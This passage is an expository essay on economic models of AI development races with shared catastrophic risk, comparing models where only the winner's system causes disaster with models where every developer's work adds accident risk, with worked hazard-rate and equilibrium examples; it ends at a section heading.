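# Who creates the danger in a technology race: the winner's deployment or every developer's work

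## Races, prizes and a catastrophe borne by everyone

In a technology race, several developers work toward the same technology, and whoever finishes first gains the most. Economists have modeled such races mathematically since about 1980, at first with patents in mind. In those early models, firms spend money on research, one firm wins, and the others lose the money they spent. Some technologies carry a larger risk. An escaped virus, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers cannot control, could ruin every competitor and a great many people who never entered the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that share a risk of this kind, and they say this shared risk distinguishes their model from earlier models of research races.

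Anyone who adds a shared catastrophe to a race model has to specify what can cause it. In one family of models, only the winner's finished system can cause it. In the other, every developer's work can cause it from the first day, even if that developer never finishes.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of rival companies voiced support. The usual obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, is a firm's fear of holding back while a rival keeps going at full speed. How worrying this is depends partly on how much harm the rival's work can do to the rest of the world before the rival wins, or even if it never wins.

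### What a race model contains

A race model has developers, a choice they make, a prize, and a catastrophe. The developers may be companies, laboratories or states. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The developers choose some form of effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race) and can change it at any moment. In other models, each developer chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. Either way, a developer can improve its chance of finishing first by accepting more danger.

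In the simpler models, the race has a definite finish, and the first developer to reach it wins the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so being ahead is profitable at every moment.

Catastrophe here means a disaster that ends the race and harms every participant, whoever caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms consider no other loss. They add that firms that also cared about the damage to society would find restraint easier. A disaster that harms only the participant who caused it is a private setback. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this kind of risk in a race for AI supremacy, where participants who ignore safety procedures risk only their own accumulated winnings.

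Even a selfish developer has some reason to be careful if a catastrophe would harm everyone, because it would lose its own prize too. That reason is weaker than it should be because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

To work out what developers will do under these pressures, modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give the simple test of whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same time.

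An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Holt and Roth describe how American appeals judges competed for law clerks by making offers a little earlier than their colleagues, until they were hiring students two years ahead on first-year grades alone. Judges and students had to decide too early and with too little information, but a judge who waited risked losing the best candidates. Two developers who both skimp on testing can be stuck in the same way. Holt and Roth also report that people in experiments often cooperate where defecting is the equilibrium, so an equilibrium is better read as a description of incentives than as a forecast.

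### How much it hurts to lose

A developer whose rival finishes first, safely, may share in benefits such as cheaper medicines, or may end up bankrupt or under a hostile power. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the term enmity, written e, for how bad a developer considers a rival's safe success compared with its own. A developer's own safe success is worth 1 to it, a rival's is worth 1 − e, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The developer therefore does not care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than catastrophe when e = 1.

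The parameter e is the largest risk of catastrophe that a developer would accept to win for certain, when the alternative is that a rival wins for certain and safely. For example, a developer with e = 0.2 values a rival's safe success at 0.8, the same as an 80 percent chance of its own success with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so it would accept a risk of up to 20 percent. A developer with e = 1 would accept any risk.

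Enmity also lowers the payoff developers can expect from a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each developer's expected payoff when n developers are equally likely to win and any winner would avoid catastrophe with the same probability, p. The formula simplifies to p × (1 − e(n − 1)/n), where e is the level of enmity. For two developers with e = 0.2 and p = 0.9, each can expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Without enmity, each could expect 0.90, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

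The same paper points out that the Armstrong model assumes every developer gets zero in a catastrophe. Enmity concerns only who wins, so even a developer that hates its rival gains nothing if the rival's system fails.

### Hazard rates and survival

Races unfold over time, so the models need a measure of danger per month or per year. The standard measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, compares it to a car's speedometer. A reading of 45 miles an hour gives the speed at this instant, which may change in the next. Finding how far the car has gone means adding up its speed over the journey.

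Adding up a hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate is constant, H is simply the rate multiplied by the time. If it varies, H is the area under its curve. Two formulas then convert H into probabilities:

- survival probability (the event has not yet happened) = exp(−H)
- probability that the event has happened = 1 − exp(−H)

In Gan's worked example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, so the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The survival probability is exp(−0.12), or about 89 percent, which leaves a probability of about 11 percent that the event happens.

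The chance of catastrophe over the year is 11 percent rather than 12 because each month's danger matters only if every earlier month passed safely. One can also calculate the risk month by month, by multiplying together twelve 99 percent chances of survival, and get almost the same answer. This multiplication becomes the exponential as the intervals get shorter and shorter.

When H is small, the correction hardly matters, and people often treat H as the probability. Over longer periods this causes large errors. Five years at 1 percent a month give H = 0.60 and a probability of 45 percent. Ten years give H = 1.20, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1, and the probability is 70 percent. The timing of the risk within the period doesn't change H. Six months at 0.5 percent a month followed by six at 1.5 percent give H = 0.12, the same as a year at 1 percent a month.

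When several independent causes could each produce an event, their hazard rates add and their survival probabilities multiply. NIST describes a machine's possible causes of failure as racing independently to reach failure first. Developers do respond to each other, but in a race model they do so when they choose their speed or precautions. Once those choices have fixed the hazard rates, the rates add as they do for machine parts, provided that no single shared cause leads to several of the accidents.

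### Two places to put the danger

Imagine that a city holds a competition to design a bridge, and that all the engineers who enter live in the city and will drive across it. Several of the designs have hidden flaws, but the city builds only the winning design, so flaws in the others do no harm. The bridge can collapse only if the winning design is flawed and the city opens the bridge.

A winner-only model assumes that catastrophe can come only from the system of the developer that finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in a footnote, which adds that the safety check applies to "only the winning team". The model treats the danger as a single random draw at the end of the race. The size of the danger may depend on everything that happened during the race, since a hurried team may well build a worse system, but no catastrophe can happen until a developer finishes.

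Several laboratories might each handle a dangerous pathogen while trying to develop a vaccine. Any of them could have a leak on any working day, and the leak could start an epidemic whether the laboratory was a month from success or had no prospect of it. The epidemic would harm its competitors too.

In an every-contestant model, each developer's ongoing work adds to the chance of catastrophe, whether or not that developer wins. Gan's model is of this type, and in it a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain. The danger builds up separately at each site for as long as the work goes on.

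An estimate for pathogen research shows how small hazards add up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites Klotz's estimate for 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird-flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Klotz put the chance of an accidental release into the community at 15.8 percent over five years. In the terms above, that is a cumulative hazard of 0.172 over 70 laboratory-years, or about 0.25 percent per laboratory per year (the paper gives 0.3 percent). One such laboratory alone would have a release risk of only about 1.2 percent in five years. The calculation does not depend on which laboratory was ahead. Most releases would die out, and Klotz put the chance of a pandemic at roughly 2.5 percent.

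When a technology's danger arises and whose work creates it are separate questions. The bridge and the pathogen laboratories differ on both, so describing the contrast as danger from using a technology versus danger from making it is close but merges the two questions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) models a hazard that "comes from developing the technology, not from using it", so firms that stop developing can go on enjoying what they have already built without further risk. In that model, the firms at the frontier are the ones that raise the hazard.

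### Two developers, with numbers

Both assumptions can be applied to the same small example, a race between a leader (the developer closest to finishing) and a laggard (the one trailing developer). Three numbers describe each developer. The completion rate, a, is the hazard rate at which the developer finishes the technology. The accident rate, h, is the hazard rate at which the developer's work causes catastrophe before anyone has finished. The deployment failure probability, p, is the chance that the developer's finished system causes catastrophe when deployed.

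| | Completion rate, a (per year) | Accident rate, h (per year) | Deployment failure probability, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.30 | 0.01 | 10 percent |
| Trailing developer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 20 percent |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company or country. The trailing developer is the more dangerous of the two by assumption, and a real one might be more careful than the leader.

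The first two columns are rates, and the formulas for hazards apply to both, even though finishing is good news. A completion rate of 0.30 a year means that the leader, working undisturbed, has a 26 percent chance of finishing within a year (1 − exp(−0.30)) and an average wait of three years and four months. The trailing developer has about a 5 percent chance and an average wait of 20 years. The accident rates imply roughly a 1 percent and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe per year of work. The last column is a one-time probability that applies only if that developer finishes and deploys.

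The rates stay constant, so the leader's chance of finishing within the next year is the same after three years of work as on the first day. "Closest to finishing" can therefore only mean having the shortest expected wait. This assumption is unrealistic for research, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

A pure winner-only model uses a and p and sets both accident rates to zero. The race can then end only when someone finishes, which happens at a combined rate of 0.35 a year, so there is a 70 percent chance that it is still on after a year. A pure every-contestant model uses a and h and sets both deployment failure probabilities to zero. An accident at either developer can then also end the race, which raises the combined rate to 0.38 and lowers the chance that it is still on after a year to 68 percent. A model can also use a, p and h together to include both kinds of danger.

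The two versions of the race look nearly the same from outside, but they can have different implications for whether a trailing developer, which is unlikely to win, should press on, take more care, or stop. They can also differ on how much its exit would change the probability of catastrophe for everyone else, and on whether a shorter race is safer.

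## Models in which only the winner's system can cause catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues circulated the best-known winner-only model in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later models of AI races extend or challenge it. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows that its warning about crowded races depends on the assumption that losing teams can do no harm.

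### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

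The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. The winner therefore chooses the deployment failure probability, p = 1 − s, which was fixed in the two-developer example. With enmity e, the payoffs are still 1 for a team's own safe success, 1 − e for a rival's and 0 for a catastrophe.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. That point will rarely decide the race if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, almost any team can beat almost any other by being careless enough.

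The footnote that restricts the safety check to the winner gives a reason. If a careless team's AI goes wrong first, that team has built the first AI and so has won. This makes the restriction partly a matter of definition. This reasoning works for catastrophes caused by a finished AI, since the first of those cannot come from a loser. It doesn't rule out a catastrophe from an unfinished system, which the model doesn't include.

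Fudenberg and Koh also class the model as a static game, in which each team makes a single, final decision. A hazard rate therefore has no time over which to accumulate.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, varying what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They defend this assumption by arguing that AI developers know their staff and funding but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

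All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

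In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, for a risk of 50 percent, and five teams each choose s = 1/5, for a risk of 80 percent.

The n in this formula comes entirely from the loss. The gain from cutting corners is ε/μ however many teams there are, because a team with more rivals is less likely to be in front but more likely to have someone just ahead of it, and the two effects cancel. The loss shrinks as teams are added, because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and a team with more rivals is less likely to win. This reasoning would fail if a losing team's carelessness could also cause a catastrophe.

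### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose a team with capability x chooses a safety level s(x), and stronger teams end up with higher scores, so the strongest team wins. A team with capability x then wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are weaker.

Again the team considers lowering its safety by ε. Its score rises by ε. Since the scores of its rivals rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), the extra score carries it past rivals who are stronger by up to ε/(1 − s′(x)). Its chance of winning therefore rises by

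ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)],

and each unit of that chance is worth es(x), as before. The loss is ε times the probability of winning anyway, or ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling leaves

es(x)(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through zero, s(x) = kx, solves this equation. Substituting it gives ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1), and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

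Weak teams take the greatest risks, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. The strongest of the n teams wins, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1). The overall risk is therefore 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is at most en − e + 1. When μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five.

### When all capabilities are public

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two teams matter, and Δ is the gap in capability between them. The top team wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it, so its safety level depends on what the second team would do.

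To win, the second team would have to make up the gap by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the top team's safety level. It would then win an AI that is safe with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The top team chooses s = Δ/e, because the second team would overtake it if s were higher. If the gap Δ is larger than e, the top team chooses s = 1. For example, if Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the top team chooses s = 0.6. The second team could then win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less to it than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it gets by losing. The second team's exit would widen the gap, but a third team's exit would change nothing once capabilities are known.

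In this equilibrium the second team matches the leader's score exactly and loses the tie. Its safety level is s − Δ, which is zero when e = 1, so it takes no precautions. Under the winner-only assumption, the runner-up's lack of precautions raises the risk only by putting pressure on the leader.

The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is no larger than e, the overall risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]. At μ = 1 and e = 1, this is again 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The match with the private case is a coincidence of these values and disappears when enmity is lower.

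| Risk of catastrophe at μ = 1 | e = 1, two teams | e = 1, five teams | e = 0.5, two teams | e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities public | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues highlight the top row, which shows that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks, and so do two teams that learn they are neck and neck. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the parameters. With two teams at e = 0.5, public information is safer when μ = 1, but at μ = 4 the risk is about 5 percent when teams know only their own capability and 12 percent when everything is public. More teams usually mean more danger, but a large μ can reverse this. In the private case at μ = 4, five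 teams are slightly safer than two (4.0 percent against 4.7), because a strong winner takes no risks and at least one of five teams is likely to be strong.

Since only the winner's care affects the risk, a remedy has to change only the winner's choice and can leave the losers' safety practices as they were. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models one such remedy, a pledge by every firm to give away a share τ of the prize if it wins. If the firms regard the donations as a fraction w as bad as a catastrophe, the pledge multiplies their effective enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). For two bitter rivals (e = 1) who each pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like (w = 0.2), effective enmity falls to 0.56. With public capabilities and μ = 1, the risk then falls from 67 to 45 percent.

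### Why put all the danger at the finish?

The winner-only assumption combines three claims: nothing is dangerous before a system is completed, the first completed system ends the race, and the danger depends only on how careful the winner is. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

One argument for these models is that a technology endangers everyone only once it is complete. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful. If only a system that powerful can harm everyone, an unfinished one can at worst set back its own developer. The early atomic bomb is a good example. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts physicists' fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Only a working bomb could have done that, so the German project, which never produced one, contributed nothing to the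 danger. The assumption also simplifies the model, because one random draw at the end replaces the separate risks during development.

An AI system may become dangerous well before its developers consider it finished, and training it may itself be risky. In Gan's model, all of the hazard comes before completion. One possible reason for there being none afterwards is that a very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month race falls in the last three months, so a winner-only model that places all the risk at the finish is a reasonable approximation of the timing. It would still get the source wrong, because Gan divides the hazard equally among three laboratories moving at the same speed, and two thirds of it therefore comes from laboratories other than the one about to win.

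In these models, the race ends when the first developer finishes. Patent races work this way, and AI races may too if the first system gives its owner enough power to stop everyone else, which is disputed. Polborn rejects the assumption that the first completion ends the race and lets every player finish its own product. Catastrophe then depends on the least restrained player, regardless of who wins the commercial contest.

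In Polborn's model, two rivals are more reckless than five, provided that they value winning less than they fear catastrophe. Loosening restraint a little improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This value is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. Whoever becomes the most reckless raises the risk whether or not they win. In Armstrong's model, carelessness raises the risk only if the careless player wins, so the added risk is discounted by 1/N and players in a crowded race have less reason to be careful. The two models also use different rules for choosing the winner, so the source of danger is not the only reason that adding competitors has opposite effects. Still, whether either model supports merging laboratories or splitting them up depends first on whether losers can cause harm.

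In Polborn's model, total recklessness is always an equilibrium because one player's caution cannot make the world safer while another is reckless. In a race where only the winner's system can cause catastrophe, by contrast, a cautious team knows that its caution will make the world safer if it wins.

These models assume that the danger depends only on the winner's own care. The developer that deploys a system decides how much to test it and when to release it, so its care is the natural thing to model. But care sometimes has little effect on the danger. A nuclear explosion was either going to ignite the atmosphere or not, and the Manhattan Project's scientists could only calculate whether it would, then decide whether to go ahead. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set the highest acceptable odds at about three in a million. Other developers' conduct may matter as well,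 because a rival that loses the race may still own a capable and badly designed system. A later model addresses this possibility directly.

### Giving the loser's carelessness some weight

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call two features of the Armstrong model extreme: the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner creates risk. They relax the first in their base model and the second in an extension. In the base model, the winner's safety alone therefore determines whether there is a disaster, as in the 2013 Armstrong model.

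Their race has two developers, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 73 percent at m = 10. At m = 0 each developer has an even chance, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the Armstrong race.

More decisive races are more dangerous because developers will cut more corners for a small lead. Emery and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness (m), unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one that is close to a coin toss. They also confirm that knowing nothing about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing something.

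The warning against publicity is weaker, because in the main example (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9) public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, developers who can see that they are far apart have little reason to take risks and become much more careful, so only close pairs still race. Developers who know only their own capability can never be sure that they are far apart, so they keep taking risks. Keeping AI progress secret therefore makes sense only if small leads settle the race.

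In the extension, the safety level that determines the risk is a weighted sum. For two developers it is

γ × (the winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (the loser's safety),

and γ = 1 restores the winner-only assumption. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as weight shifts to the loser, as long as the winner counts for at least half. (With public capabilities the pattern reverses below one half, but they regard that range as unrealistic.)

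In the no-information case, when the higher score always wins, the formula for the safety level reduces to s = μ[1 − e(1 − γ)]/(2e), with a maximum of 1. At μ = 1 and e = 1 this is γ/2, so the risk is 50 percent when only the winner matters (γ = 1) and 75 percent when the two developers count equally (γ = 1/2). Both developers are equally careful in this example, so the whole increase comes from moral hazard, meaning that each developer gives up speed to take precautions but gets only part of the safety benefit. When developers know their capabilities, there is also a selection effect, because losers tend to be weak teams, and weak teams tend to take fewer precautions.

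The published version of the paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023), retains these conclusions. It reports that greater influence for the loser makes the race more dangerous, whatever the developers know. This relaxes the winner-only assumption, but only partly. The loser's carelessness now affects the odds of catastrophe, but the model still makes a single random draw for catastrophe after somebody has won, so no accident can happen during the race.

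### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

The newest models mostly add economics or geopolitics but still assume that only the winner's system can cause catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

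They treat doom as a possible result of achieving AGI, one that can make the expected payoff from achieving it negative. This fits a model in which the risk depends on the safety of the firm that achieves AGI, but it would also fit one in which the risk depends on the safety of the whole industry. Fudenberg, in *Racing to Ruin*, describes their work as the Armstrong game with market structure added, and that description favours the winner-only reading.

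For a fixed pool of resources, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it the firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on danger reverses at the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry.

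Dziuda explains that a firm may as well compete and hope to win, even if it expects the result to be bad, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. This explanation appears in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap and calls it the "suicide region": conditions under which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. The payoffs that *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) writes out for this kind of race make the arithmetic plain. Let V be the value of a safe system, S the share of it that goes to the follower, q the chance that deployment is safe, D the loss in a catastrophe, and I the leader's investment. Then

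- the leader gets (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- the follower gets SqV − (1 − q)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a firm compares leading with following. Suppose S = 0.2, q = 0.9, D = 20, I = 1 and V = 3. The leader then expects −0.84 and the follower −1.46. Each firm would rather lead than follow, but both would do better if nobody built the system, because each would then get zero. With the other values fixed, this trap holds for any V between about 1.9 and 4.2. A larger D widens the range of V in which the firms race despite expecting a loss.

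The argument that a firm "may as well join" the race depends heavily on whether the danger comes only from the winner's system or also from development. If only the winner's system is dangerous, a firm that joins changes who might win and how hard the others push, but its development work causes no accidents. If development is also hazardous, the argument is much weaker, because each new entrant is another possible source of accidents. The same distinction matters for the publicly funded, safety-first AGI project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think could improve matters in some circumstances. In their model, such a project can help by winning with a safer system or by making its private rivals more cautious. If development is itself hazardous, the project's own accident risk must be subtracted from those benefits.

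A larger D can matter if states are able to prevent the system from being built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race toward superintelligence, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which carries none. The winner's choice still sets the risk. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows catastrophe to be far worse than any defeat. If it is bad enough, pausing is better for each state even when the other races.

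At lower costs, the outcome depends on how the states compare. States that are nearly equal are the most tempted to race. In other cases, both would pause if each trusted the other to do so. In another range, the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe, but the laggard does not because it sees a small chance to overtake.

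## Models in which every developer's work creates accident risk

Models in which every developer's work creates accident risk take their mathematics from early patent-race models, in which each firm makes its discovery at a random time. Adding a second random time for each firm, when it causes an accident, gives the simplest model in which a developer can endanger everyone without coming close to winning.

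### Effort buys a completion rate

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay a sum x at the start of the race. A larger payment buys a higher completion rate, a, with diminishing returns beyond some point. A firm without rivals would finish by time t with probability 1 − exp(−at). The first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

Because independent hazard rates add, the first completion arrives at rate Σa, the sum of all the firms' rates. Each firm's chance of being first is its share of that total, a/Σa. A firm with a completion rate of 0.30 a year therefore beats a rival with a rate of 0.05 in six races out of seven.

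Loury found that each firm spends less when more rivals enter, although the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, made one change and got the opposite result for the individual firm. In their version, a firm pays for its research as it goes and stops paying as soon as anybody succeeds. If W is the value of the prize and r is the discount rate (how fast a reward loses value with waiting), a firm's expected profit is

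- Wa/(Σa + r) − x in Loury's model
- (Wa − x)/(Σa + r), minus any fixed cost, in Lee and Wilde's.

An extra rival raises Σa, which shrinks the expected prize in both formulas. In the second, it also shrinks the expected research cost, because the race will probably end sooner, and each firm then spends at a higher rate. So whether more rivals make each firm increase its effort can depend on when firms pay for their research.

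*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) lets firms vary their effort over time, up to a date when they give up. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends on how fast it is acquiring knowledge at that moment. In equilibrium, firms work harder as time passes. With perfect patent protection, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, but if imitators also earn something, more rivals can lead each firm to work less.

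In all three models, a firm's earlier research has no effect on its chance of success today, a property called memorylessness. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is hardly a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. They find that when experience raises the completion rate and the prize is too small to support two firms, a tiny head start can make the rival drop out, unless the rival can leapfrog the leader. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, considers the memoryless model convenient and perhaps a reasonable approximation in some industries, but warns that its results do not apply to other plausible kinds of research.

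The two-developer example has constant rates, so it is memoryless too. It can show how accident risk adds up across developers, but not how a leader builds on its lead.

### A second clock for accidents

In these models, each developer has an accident rate, h, as well as a completion rate. The race ends at the first completion or accident by any developer.

The chance that no clock has rung by time t is exp(−(Σa + Σh)t). If none has, the chance that an accident ends the race in the next short interval dt is Σh × dt. Multiplying these two and adding up the results over all times gives

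probability that an accident comes before any completion = Σh/(Σh + Σa).

In the two-developer example, Σh = 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and Σa = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The probability of catastrophe is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.35) = 0.03/0.38, or 7.9 percent. Dividing any one of the four individual values by 0.38 gives the probability that the race ends in the corresponding way.

| How the race ends | Rate (per year) | Probability |
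|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes | 0.30 | 78.9% |
| Trailing developer finishes | 0.05 | 13.2% |
| Leader has an accident | 0.01 | 2.6% |
| Trailing developer has an accident | 0.02 | 5.3% |

The trailing developer wins fewer than one race in seven but causes two thirds of the catastrophes, so its chance of winning is a poor measure of the danger it adds.

The 7.9 percent is the accident risk over the whole race. The risk in the first year is 2.5 percent, which is 7.9 percent of the 32 percent chance that the race ends that year. It would be 3.0 percent if only the accident clocks were running, but sometimes a completion ends the race before an accident happens.

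The formula also has room for a dangerous winner. A developer finishes at rate a, and its finished system fails with probability p, so failed deployments arrive at rate a × p. Adding these to the accidents gives

total probability of catastrophe = (Σh + Σap)/(Σh + Σa).

With the deployment failure probabilities from the example, Σap = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the total is 0.07/0.38, or 18.4 percent.

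### When numbers and speed make no difference

Suppose every developer has the same accident ratio, c, so that h = ca for each of them. Then Σh = cΣa, and the probability that an accident comes first is

cΣa/(cΣa + Σa) = c/(1 + c).

When all developers have the same accident ratio, the risk does not depend on how many there are or how fast they work. If the ratio is 0.1, the risk is 9.1 percent with one developer or ten. A second developer adds a source of accidents but also shortens the race, and the two effects cancel exactly.

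In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, adding teams usually raises the risk. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams take fewer precautions when they have more competitors, while the neutrality result holds everyone's behaviour fixed. If having more competitors led every developer to take fewer precautions, and this raised the common accident ratio from 0.10 to 0.15, the risk in the two-clock model would rise from 9.1 to 13.0 percent.

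When developers have different accident ratios, Σh/Σa is the average of their ratios, weighted by completion rate, so the mix of developers matters. In the example, the leader's ratio is 0.033 and the trailing developer's is 0.40. The leader has six sevenths of the weight, so the average is 0.086, and 0.086/1.086 again gives 7.9 percent.

The cancellation holds only because the first completion ends every developer's accident risk. It also applies to the race as a whole, not to a fixed period. One developer with a completion rate of 0.30 and an accident ratio of 0.1 has a 2.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Two such developers together have a 4.4 percent chance, because adding the second makes both accidents and completions happen sooner.

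Constant rates also rule out any benefit from delay. A developer that works at half speed, with half the danger per month, takes twice as long and creates the same total risk. People who argue for slower AI development usually expect safety research to progress in the meantime, but the two-clock model cannot represent that progress.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan's model allows for accident risk from every developer's work. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The share that goes to capability research, x, determines the lab's arrival date, so the date is not random.

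At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the capability share delays arrival by only about four months. The delay is short partly because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. Computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when the later stages begin.

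The danger at each moment comes from one equation:

hazard rate = [state hazard + step hazard × pace] × exp(−S).

**State hazard** is danger that builds up with time spent at a capability level. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan explains that while a model is in use, it has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions, and people have repeated opportunities to misuse it. **Step hazard** is danger that builds up with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is risky in itself. Multiplying step hazard by the pace (the capability gained per month) puts it in the same units as state hazard.

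Suppose a lab advances from one level of capability to another, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.05. If the advance takes five months, it adds 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 to the cumulative hazard. If it takes ten, it adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Taking twice as long doubles the accumulated state hazard but doesn't change the step hazard. During a complete pause, state hazard continues to accumulate but step hazard does not.

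In the model as described so far, slowing down only increases the danger. The benefit of slowing down comes from S, the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both kinds of danger. In Gan's baseline, a lab gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, or 1.03 a year. A year of safety research therefore multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by exp(−1.03), or 0.36, a reduction of nearly two thirds. Knowledge gained early reduces the hazard for more of development, and half of the baseline learning takes only time, without dedicated computing power.

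Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. The amount matters because if it were zero, every extra month would add exposure, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

### What one more month is worth

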